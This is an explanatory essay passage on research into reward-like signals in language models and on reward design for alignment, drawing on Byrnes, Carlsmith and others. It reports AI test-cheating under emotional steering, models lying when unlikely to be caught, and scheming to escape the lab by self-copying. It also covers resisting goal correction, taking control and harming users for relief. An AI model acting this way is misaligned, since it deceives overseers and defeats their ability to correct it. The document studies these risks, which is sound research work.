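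### Finding the neurons

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They gave models mostly maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partly written answer is the chance that the model will reach the correct final answer if it continues.

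The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict this value from the activity of the neurons in one layer. Then they discarded the neurons the probe weighted least. Its predictions hardly got worse with less than 1% of the neurons left. These remaining neurons are the value neurons. The team found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and in tests of science, coding and instruction following as well as maths.

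The probe's predictions are only moderately good. Xu and colleagues measured how often the probe rated a problem the model later solved above one it later failed. Guessing would score 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests, compared with 0.52 for asking the models how confident they were and 0.62 for using the length of the question. For the smallest model, question length worked better than the value neurons. By the end of an answer, the probe mostly scored above 0.8.

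To find dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs and had the model finish each answer several times from every break. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed from the break before a paragraph and 7 of 10 succeed from the break after it, the paragraph has raised the value from 0.2 to 0.7, a prediction error of about +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors, again from a small share of the neurons. In their examples, one neuron's activity rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a mistake. On average, though, the predicted errors matched the actual ones only loosely. Even among paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, the correlation between the two averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model.

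The second probe still improved accuracy when a program used it to choose each step. The program had the model write four candidates for a step and kept the one with the highest predicted error. Accuracy on a maths test averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. Because the program chose the steps, the result doesn't show that the models use the signal themselves.

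### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer of a Qwen model to zero.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Harder maths (MATH500) | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall (EntityQuestions) | 27.2% | 24.2% |

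In another layer, the same treatment reduced accuracy on the harder maths test to 1.2%. Removing random neurons, or neurons chosen by a probe for predicting the next word, made almost no difference.

The value neurons evidently matter for reasoning, but perhaps not because they carry value. Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary because a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. They did not remove the dopamine neurons.

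The damage also looks more like a loss of ability than a loss of motivation, though we can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone. Without dopamine, Berridge's rats stopped seeking food but still reacted normally to sugar water on their tongues. Similarly, a model that had lost only its motivation to answer correctly might give up early but still solve a problem when made to work through every step.

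The value neurons carried over fairly well between tasks and between related models. A probe trained on the harder maths test also predicted success on the easier one. Judging from the reported overlap, roughly 45% of the top value neurons in a base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, were also top value neurons in each of two models that other teams had made from it by reinforcement learning, compared with about 1% by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create this system from nothing. Such a signal is also useful for predicting text, since what people write next often depends on whether their argument is working.

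### Prediction errors during a game

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B while it learned a game from its prompt, with instructions to earn as many points as possible. The first choice, left or right, led to an apple or an orange and earned nothing. The second choice earned points. To do well, the model had to value the first choice by what it led to. Over 30 rounds it often found the best route, while a smaller Llama model did no better than chance.

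Using sparse autoencoders, researchers found a feature about halfway through Llama's layers whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a simulated learner. Its activity jumped when the researchers changed the rules in the middle of a game. When they set the feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points and its choices became less like the simulated learner's. Switching off an unrelated feature did not make its choices less like the learner's.

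In a second task, Llama read records of simple agents finding their way across a grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions were better when the records gave the true rewards than when they gave random ones. Switching off four features that closely matched the agents' prediction errors made Llama's predictions significantly worse.

These rewards were arbitrary points, so the signals are not limited to whether an answer is correct. But the rewards in the grid task went to other agents, so Llama can apparently calculate a prediction error for somebody else's goal, just as a pretrained model can track a character's secret wish for a job. Finding such a signal in a model therefore doesn't show that the model wants the reward.

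### Why "dopamine neuron" is a misleading name

A burst of dopamine changes connections in the striatum, whereas a burst of activity in a model with fixed weights affects only the current computation and any later ones in the same conversation that draw on it. This can still be a kind of learning, since Llama got better at the game as it played.

The difference remains even during training. In mice, pulses of light that release dopamine can replace a natural reward, as Mesa describes. But if a researcher raised the activity of a model's dopamine neurons after a wrong answer in reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader would still score the answer as wrong, and that score would determine the update. I would call them error-tracking neurons, because the evidence shows that they track changes in expected success but doesn't show that they teach the model anything.

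### Telling confidence from wanting

Value neurons may represent confidence without any wanting, just as a weather forecaster can be 90% sure of rain and hope for sunshine. Xu and colleagues always rewarded correct answers, so their experiments could not separate expecting to be right from valuing being right.

A further experiment could test whether a model's value neurons represent confidence or how worthwhile a problem is. Researchers would offer the model two problems that it is equally likely to solve, and raise the activity of these neurons while it reads one of them. If the model then picked that problem, this would not yet be evidence of wanting, because greater confidence could lead to the same choice, just as a student who wants good marks picks the questions they feel sure about. The researchers would therefore repeat the test, giving points only for wrong answers. The model should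 now avoid the problem if the neurons represent confidence, but still choose it if they represent how worthwhile the problem is.

A signal that passes that test would count as a value estimate that sets what the model pursues, but not as a drive. A drive should persist even when the predicted reward repeatedly fails to arrive, which should lower a value estimate. A drive should also survive a change of role, just as an actor playing a glutton still loses interest in food when full.

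| Test | Confidence estimate | Value estimate | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the signal for one of two problems when only wrong answers earn points | The model avoids that problem | The model chooses it | The model chooses it |
| Have the model play a character with different aims | Little change | The signal follows the character's aims | Little change |
| Repeatedly pair the signal with something neutral, with no reward | No preference | A preference that fades | A preference that lasts |

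### Changing what a model chooses

Some signals in language models directly affect choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activations that predicted its preferences. They then added this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other's. The model chose a given task about 99% of the time when they added the direction to it and about 1% of the time when they subtracted it. A random direction had no effect.

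True statements also scored higher than false ones along the same direction, which suggests that preference and correctness overlap inside the model. Harmful tasks normally scored well below harmless ones, but they scored somewhat above them when the model played an evil character. A similar probe that used only a separate model's representation of the text did not show this reversal. By the criteria above, the direction is a value estimate that belongs to whichever character the model is playing.

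Emotion-like representations also affect a model's choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions, and calculated a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations on an activity's words raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over an alternative half the time would be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

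The researchers also gave the model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they went from subtracting the "desperate" direction to adding it, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The "calm" direction had the opposite effect. When the model cheated with the "desperate" direction added, its writing often showed no sign of emotion.

Without any intervention, the "desperate" direction became more active as tests kept failing and when the model detected how much of its text limit it had used. This is the closest of these results to hunger, because the direction responds to a shortage and changes behaviour. But the model had to read about the shortage, and the same direction is active when a character in a story is desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant, and think the model learned these representations mostly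 in pretraining.

Adding "blissful" to an activity's words may also work much like describing the activity as blissful in the prompt. If so, the edit changes how the model represents the activity, as editing the cheese channels did for the maze agent.

### A preference with no visible cause

To deal with this problem, Berg and Kaiser (2026, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*) had a model write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had it process the finished text again, and added a positive or negative emotional direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched the direction off before asking the model to choose where to continue. The words were identical in every condition, so the only difference was in the cache, the stored results of earlier processing that a model uses as it writes.

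In five of the seven models, a more positive direction reliably made the zone more attractive, and random directions had much smaller effects. The effect reversed when Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid. Mice similarly avoid places where researchers have activated their hunger neurons.

The comparison with mice fails because the effect did not depend on who had visited the zones. When the passages described a visit by someone called Maya, the direction shifted the model's own choice just as much. It also shifted the model's prediction of what Sam would choose, although Sam had never been to either zone. The models seem to have learned that a zone was good or bad, rather than that they had felt good or bad there.

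Berg and Kaiser also tested versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of training. After pretraining, the model already had the emotional direction, but the effect was nearly absent. It appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Berg and Kaiser cite a similar finding by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, that reinforcement learning seems to use an existing good–bad direction to represent the difference between reward and punishment. Both results suggest that later training connects choices to a direction the model learned from human text.

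### Relief

If a model has something like a drive, it should also act to change its own state. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B one tool that applied an unexplained "adjustment" and another that removed it. When the adjustment was a strongly negative direction, the model removed it on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4–5% for positive ones. It rarely sought the positive direction, applying it in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no adjustment. This looks like a drive to avoid negative states without a matching drive to seek positive ones. However, the negative direction also changed what the model wrote, so the model may have been responding to its own gloomy text.

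*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that adding a pain direction had a similar graded effect on what 25 models wrote, and Berg and Kaiser note that it also changed how models used a button that brought relief. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) casts doubt on whether such models want relief. Without an added direction, the model in that study never pressed a relief button that harmed the user. With the pain direction it sometimes did, but the same happened with a sadness direction. When relief harmed nobody, the pain direction made no detectable difference to the model's choice (73.8% compared with 74.3%), though a model that wanted relief should have been especially willing to take it then. The direction seems to have made the model more willing to do harm without making it want relief.

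None of these studies tests whether a preference lasts. Berg and Kaiser's models chose a zone straight after the last passage, in the same conversation. A follow-up experiment could let a model revisit both zones a hundred times with the direction switched off before asking it to choose again. If the preference faded, the direction would have acted like a value estimate that experience can correct. Even if the preference didn't fade, it would disappear with the cache at the end of the conversation, whereas a mouse can still avoid the same corner the next day.

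## Building AI reward functions after human social drives

Nobody has yet shown that a language model has a drive that outlasts a conversation, but developers could try to build one in. If people's kindness develops from innate social rewards, similar rewards might make an AI system kind. Developers would have to understand those rewards well enough to write them as code, and the code would have to work in a machine without a human childhood.

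### Many drives or a few

Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, may be hard because the systems lack a part that brains have. Developers make language models more capable mainly by adding weights, data and training time, much as evolution enlarged the cortex by repeating the same units. They usually add human preferences afterwards by training the network on people's judgments of its replies. Evolution instead gave animals many competing drives, so a hungry mouse that also fears owls won't pursue food regardless of the danger.

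But having many drives doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Chen and Macosko compare a program that circled endlessly in a boat race, collecting power-ups instead of finishing, to people who eat refined sugar. Unlike the program, which had a single score, these people have a full set of human drives, and they still eat the sugar.

In his Asterisk essay, Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have hardly explored training signals. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which train different compartments of its learning centre. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He also thinks a research programme could develop from a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, who takes hope from the maternal instinct, which lets a baby influence a far more capable mother. Marblestone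 adds that studying the brain may do little for AI safety if language models keep improving without brain-like learning, and that what steers a brain might not steer a superintelligence.

Byrnes wants to copy far fewer drives than Chen and Macosko's argument might suggest. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he sees basically no use in AI for love, play, loneliness or the desire to be feared. He would start with Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness pleasant, and Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to be liked. He would remove spite by fixing the friend–enemy setting at "friend". That could cause trouble, because his proposed circuit briefly simulates what another person feels, and an AI without spite might fail to simulate it in others.

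### Why punishing lies may not teach honesty

Most developer-written reward functions score an agent's actions or their results. Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 5 for a lie that succeeds, -10 for a lie the grader catches, and 0 for telling the truth.

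| Situation | Chance of getting caught | Average reward for lying |
|---|---|---|
| The grader checks everything | 95% | −9.25 |
| The grader checks half the work | 50% | −2.5 |
| The grader hardly checks | 2% | +4.7 |

The agent scores best by lying whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to one in 21, but lying to the least careful grader still earns 2.9 on average. An agent that can tell when the risk is low enough will tend to learn to lie only then. Byrnes notes that game-playing programs already learn similar exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

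Developers can also set traps, in which an agent seems to have an unwatched chance to misbehave. Byrnes recommends traps as a check, but he doubts that punishing an agent for falling into them would change its goals. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught several times learns what the guards look for, but will still walk out if a riot leaves the front gate open. Byrnes fears an AI that behaves well in the laboratory while waiting for a chance to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power.

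Byrnes admits that the argument is not conclusive. Training can reinforce undetected lies only if the agent sometimes tells them, and a language model that starts out honest may rarely do so. He also thinks that training on human ratings is too weak to turn chatbots into schemers, since it adds little to their abilities and developers limit how far it changes the weights. He is more worried about training on automatically checked results. Tests of OpenAI's o3 give this worry some support, because late in that kind of training the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. But the tests did not vary the chance of getting caught.

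### Rewards that depend on thoughts

A reward can depend partly on what the agent is thinking. Some game-playing programs already get a curiosity reward of this kind when they find something new. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align, so a reward isn't safe just because it depends on thoughts. But he believes human social rewards also depend on thoughts, and that this helps explain why most people aren't ruthless.

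His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) illustrates this with a being called Omega, which offers someone a new bargain every day. On the first day, pressing a button puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth day, pressing it destroys a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in return for a small bubble tea. Nobody will ever find out, so an agent that loses reward only when it is caught has no reason to refuse. A person still has a reason, because the thought of the dying aliens is unpleasant in itself.

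A commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing. Byrnes accepted this because he uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible.

In the lying example, suppose the agent also loses 10 whenever it recognises its own plan as deceptive. Even a successful lie then earns a net reward of −5. But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to think of the lie as tact, just as people can avoid feeling sympathy by deciding that a sufferer doesn't matter. A detector of deceptive thoughts will make mistakes, as a detector of lies does, and a capable learner may find them. Byrnes acknowledges that his argument against behaviourist rewards doesn't explain exactly how human social rewards avoid this problem.

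### Sympathy without approval

*Notes on technical alignment* starts from a scenario in which a group has built an AI that learns as the brain does and is already powerful and ruthless. The AI runs on little computing power, and other groups are at most a year or two behind. The programmers ask Byrnes what reward function to write.

Sympathy Reward would be a bad reward function on its own. It would make the AI want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and a powerful AI might achieve that by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might even replace humanity with matter arranged to feel pleasure as efficiently as possible. Byrnes instead wants a future in which people can choose to live ordinary lives or very strange ones.

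He therefore adds Approval Reward, but how it works matters. Suppose an AI multiplies a person's pleasure by a weight, then adds the approval it expects from that person.

| Option | Pleasure | Approval | Total if weight is 1 | Total if weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Drug the person | 9 | −6 | 3 | 12 |
| Make the person want the drug, then supply it | 9 | 6 | 15 | 24 |

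With a weight of 1, the AI would rather leave people alone than drug them against their will, and with a weight of 2 that preference reverses. But brainwashing them gives the highest total in both cases, so approval does not protect anyone if it is just another quantity to maximise.

Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward will also produce pride. People often imagine how they look to those they admire, and he suggests in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that someone might do this 10,000 times a day. Each time, they get a small, immediate reward. An 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor has never felt the rewards of being one, but can feel proud today of taking a chemistry class. A person can also try to be worthy of a cartoon hero, and won't plan to brainwash the hero, because the hero doesn't exist.

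Pride also affects how people feel about their own desires. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), an agent that only wants to cure cancer will want to keep wanting it, since otherwise it might stop before finding a cure, so it has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goals. A person's Approval Reward can respond to the desire itself, depending on whether friends would admire or despise it. People are therefore often glad that their values have changed, and an AI with a similar reward might be more willing to accept correction.

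### Who counts, and who is watching

The AI would need a way to detect whose feelings matter. If the detector is too narrow, the AI may care as little about people as people do about bacteria, and if it is too broad, the AI may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes leans towards a detector tuned only to people, and expects animals to do well because most people want them to, at least when it requires no sacrifice. This offers little assurance for farm animals, because treating them better would require some sacrifice.

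Byrnes also worries that kindness may depend on a balance of power. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might come up with lies that nobody could detect, and then imagining getting caught would no longer deter it. But Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and hardly minds annoying people in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares more about being honest than about being caught. He thinks such motives can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

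Byrnes also worries that an AI's desire for particular outcomes will slowly override its other motives. An AI that wants maximum pleasure but respects social norms could gradually change the norms until they allow what it wants. He counters that an AI with foresight could notice this drift and object to it. He adds that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override other motives and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some setting in between should work. But nobody knows what that setting is, and it might not stay right as the AI becomes more capable.

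### Pride in being right

Byrnes uses wine to illustrate two ways an AI could come to take pride in honesty. In his example, Bob may become a proud connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire others who love it.

Giving an AI the first kind of pride is risky. Suppose designers make it want the approval of a supervisor, Hugh. Hugh may approve of some honest answers and some flattering ones, and his approval is all they have in common. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts to how an answer seems.

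Byrnes prefers the second route. He would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding, and hope these combine with Approval Reward to produce pride in working out the truth and sharing it. He thinks his own pride in doing so developed this way. The AI could read every book and website but not change them, and would discuss with people how to protect the world from dangerous AI.

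Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but says he hates it and expects it to fail. He is unsure how the two rewards would combine, and people might ignore the AI's advice even if it were right. An AI that cared too much about the future might also stop advising and take control. Byrnes knows the plan amounts to copying part of his own temperament, and one person's account of his motives is weak evidence for how to design an AI's motives.

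### What developers would have to build

The AI would first need concepts for human emotions, labeled so that the reward function can use them. Designers might give the AI emotions of its own or search a trained network for the concepts. Byrnes leans towards searching, and the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude are a start. But the reward function would also have to distinguish whose emotion is represented, since those directions respond to characters in stories too.

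The AI would also have to use these concepts when it thinks about people. Existing software can detect faces and speech, and designers could reward the AI for paying attention to them. Finally, it would need experience, which might come from watching YouTube and from conversations in which people react to its work. The designers could choose whom it admires.

Byrnes has not built or tested this system. He wrote in December 2025 that nobody knew how to program Approval Reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he called for brain-wiring maps and other experiments to check his account of how Approval Reward works in people. He plans to study next how differences in the strength of innate drives might explain differences in personality, because he wants to know why some people seek the truth and others tell people what they want to hear.

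Researchers have built simpler internal drives. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a dish in which controllers with only 20 adjustable numbers each took turns steering a body. Controllers lasted longer near food, and mutated copies of the survivors replaced those that expired. None received a reward for approaching food. In one version, the controllers learned to use a local food signal, and the share of time spent near food rose from 3.4% to between 68% and 86%. In another, they kept the body close to the food without any sensing by constantly pushing it backward, which Shkolnikov had not intended.

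The experiment illustrates a danger of building drives by selection, which kept the trick because it worked, regardless of what the designer intended. But the experiment doesn't involve a social drive, and Shkolnikov has not tested the larger proposal to connect such a drive to a language model.

### When to stop updating an agent's desires

Even with a well-designed reward function, designers face a dilemma over whether to let rewards keep changing the agent's goals or to stop those changes at some point.

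If the changes continue, the agent's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. An agent that learns from human feedback may start by trying to help, and may later discover that it can get better feedback by threatening people's families.

If an agent's desires stop being updated, the concepts behind them can still shift as it learns. Suppose designers find the concept "human flourishing" in the network, make it strongly desirable and freeze that desire. The agent then has to decide whether an unhappy religious fundamentalist would be better off losing their faith. What people mean by flourishing includes reasons for and against. A person who is unsure can think about the case from several angles and see how each one feels. An agent without human social drives lacks these reactions and might settle the question almost at random. New technology would raise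 much stranger cases.

Stopping training just before the agent learns to cheat doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people". The desires it keeps also depend on which ones it happened to learn first. The agent might also block further changes to its desires, as people do when they avoid an addictive drug. That is good if its desires are already good, but otherwise it prevents anyone from correcting them.

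Human sympathy may combine the two options. On Byrnes's account, the brain stops updating its detector for other people when nobody is present, so a person doesn't unlearn compassion for a friend who has moved abroad. In 2025 he thought this pausing was part of why people aren't ruthless. He now considers that a mistake, because pausing alone can just as easily preserve a phobia of spiders, and the refusal to press Omega's button comes from a reward that responds to whether the aliens seem happy.

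Byrnes now leans towards letting an AI's desires keep changing, since people's do, and trusting the AI to protect the values it cares about. This approach works only if the AI's values are good before it finds the flaws in its reward function. The approach would be easier to accept for an AI that mainly gives advice than for one that acts alone. But Byrnes warns that hard thinking about philosophy could destabilize an AI's concepts even if the AI never left the laboratory.

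### Motives that are not human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, argues that an AI's motives can be safe without resembling human ones, which would make designers' task easier. He is answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to produce strange drives and expect those drives to lead to disaster. Carlsmith accepts that an AI which pushed the whole future towards a slightly wrong goal would probably destroy nearly everything people value. But he wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

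Suppose one AI refuses to deceive people because it values honesty, and another because it values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Carlsmith compares this to an image classifier that recognises cats reliably even though it makes some mistakes no person would make. Using the classifier to produce the most catlike image possible is much harder, because the search will exploit any flaw in the classifier.

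This approach requires motives that apply to actions more than to outcomes. In Carlsmith's sense, an AI that refuses to lie won't tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later. Byrnes relies on pride for much the same reason, so their disagreement is mostly about where such motives could come from. They also have different systems in mind, since Carlsmith is discussing AI that learns human concepts from text before it receives rewards, while Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that may not learn by imitating people at all.

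Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that an AI pursuing long-term results may find a way around each prohibition. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI that is smarter than people and has strange drives. His argument is strongest for systems of moderate ability that have few chances to seize power and can help with safety research. The security exercises that went wrong in 2026 give his argument mixed support. Claude Opus 4.7 could reject a rogue option once somebody had pointed it out, but often failed to spot one on its own.

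A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment*, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, favours another motive that few people have, extreme risk aversion. Suppose an AI values x dollars at 1 − e^(−x/200). A payment of $500 is worth 0.92 to it, and owning the universe is worth 1. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth only 0.5, so the AI takes the payment. Byrnes objects that the same risk aversion would encourage flattery. If pleasing but useless advice is sure to earn the $500, and people would accept honest advice only 60% of the time, honest advice is worth at most 0.6, less than the 0.92 from flattery.

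### Good character without built-in drives

Training a language model to enact a good persona may make built-in drives unnecessary. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral questions, using what they learned from human writing and from the principles Anthropic trained them on. The commenter would rather have the world ruled by something with Claude's morality than by a randomly chosen person, since social instincts did not stop most people from accepting slavery when they saw it every day.

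Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine. But he worries that reinforcement learning will weaken the influence of human text, and he expects competition to favour AI systems that are more aggressive and harder to correct. He takes no side on whether language models would still behave well as they became more powerful, because he doesn't expect them to lead to human-level general intelligence.

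The persona approach has an advantage for current models because developers already use it and can test it, while built-in social drives remain a plan for a kind of AI that doesn't exist. But developers may be able to use both. Researchers could train two copies of a language model on tasks that reward undetected lies, and penalise one copy whenever its internal activity indicates that it is planning to deceive. They would then give both copies new chances to lie unobserved, and use a separate method to check whether the penalised copy had become honest or had only learned to represent its lies differently.
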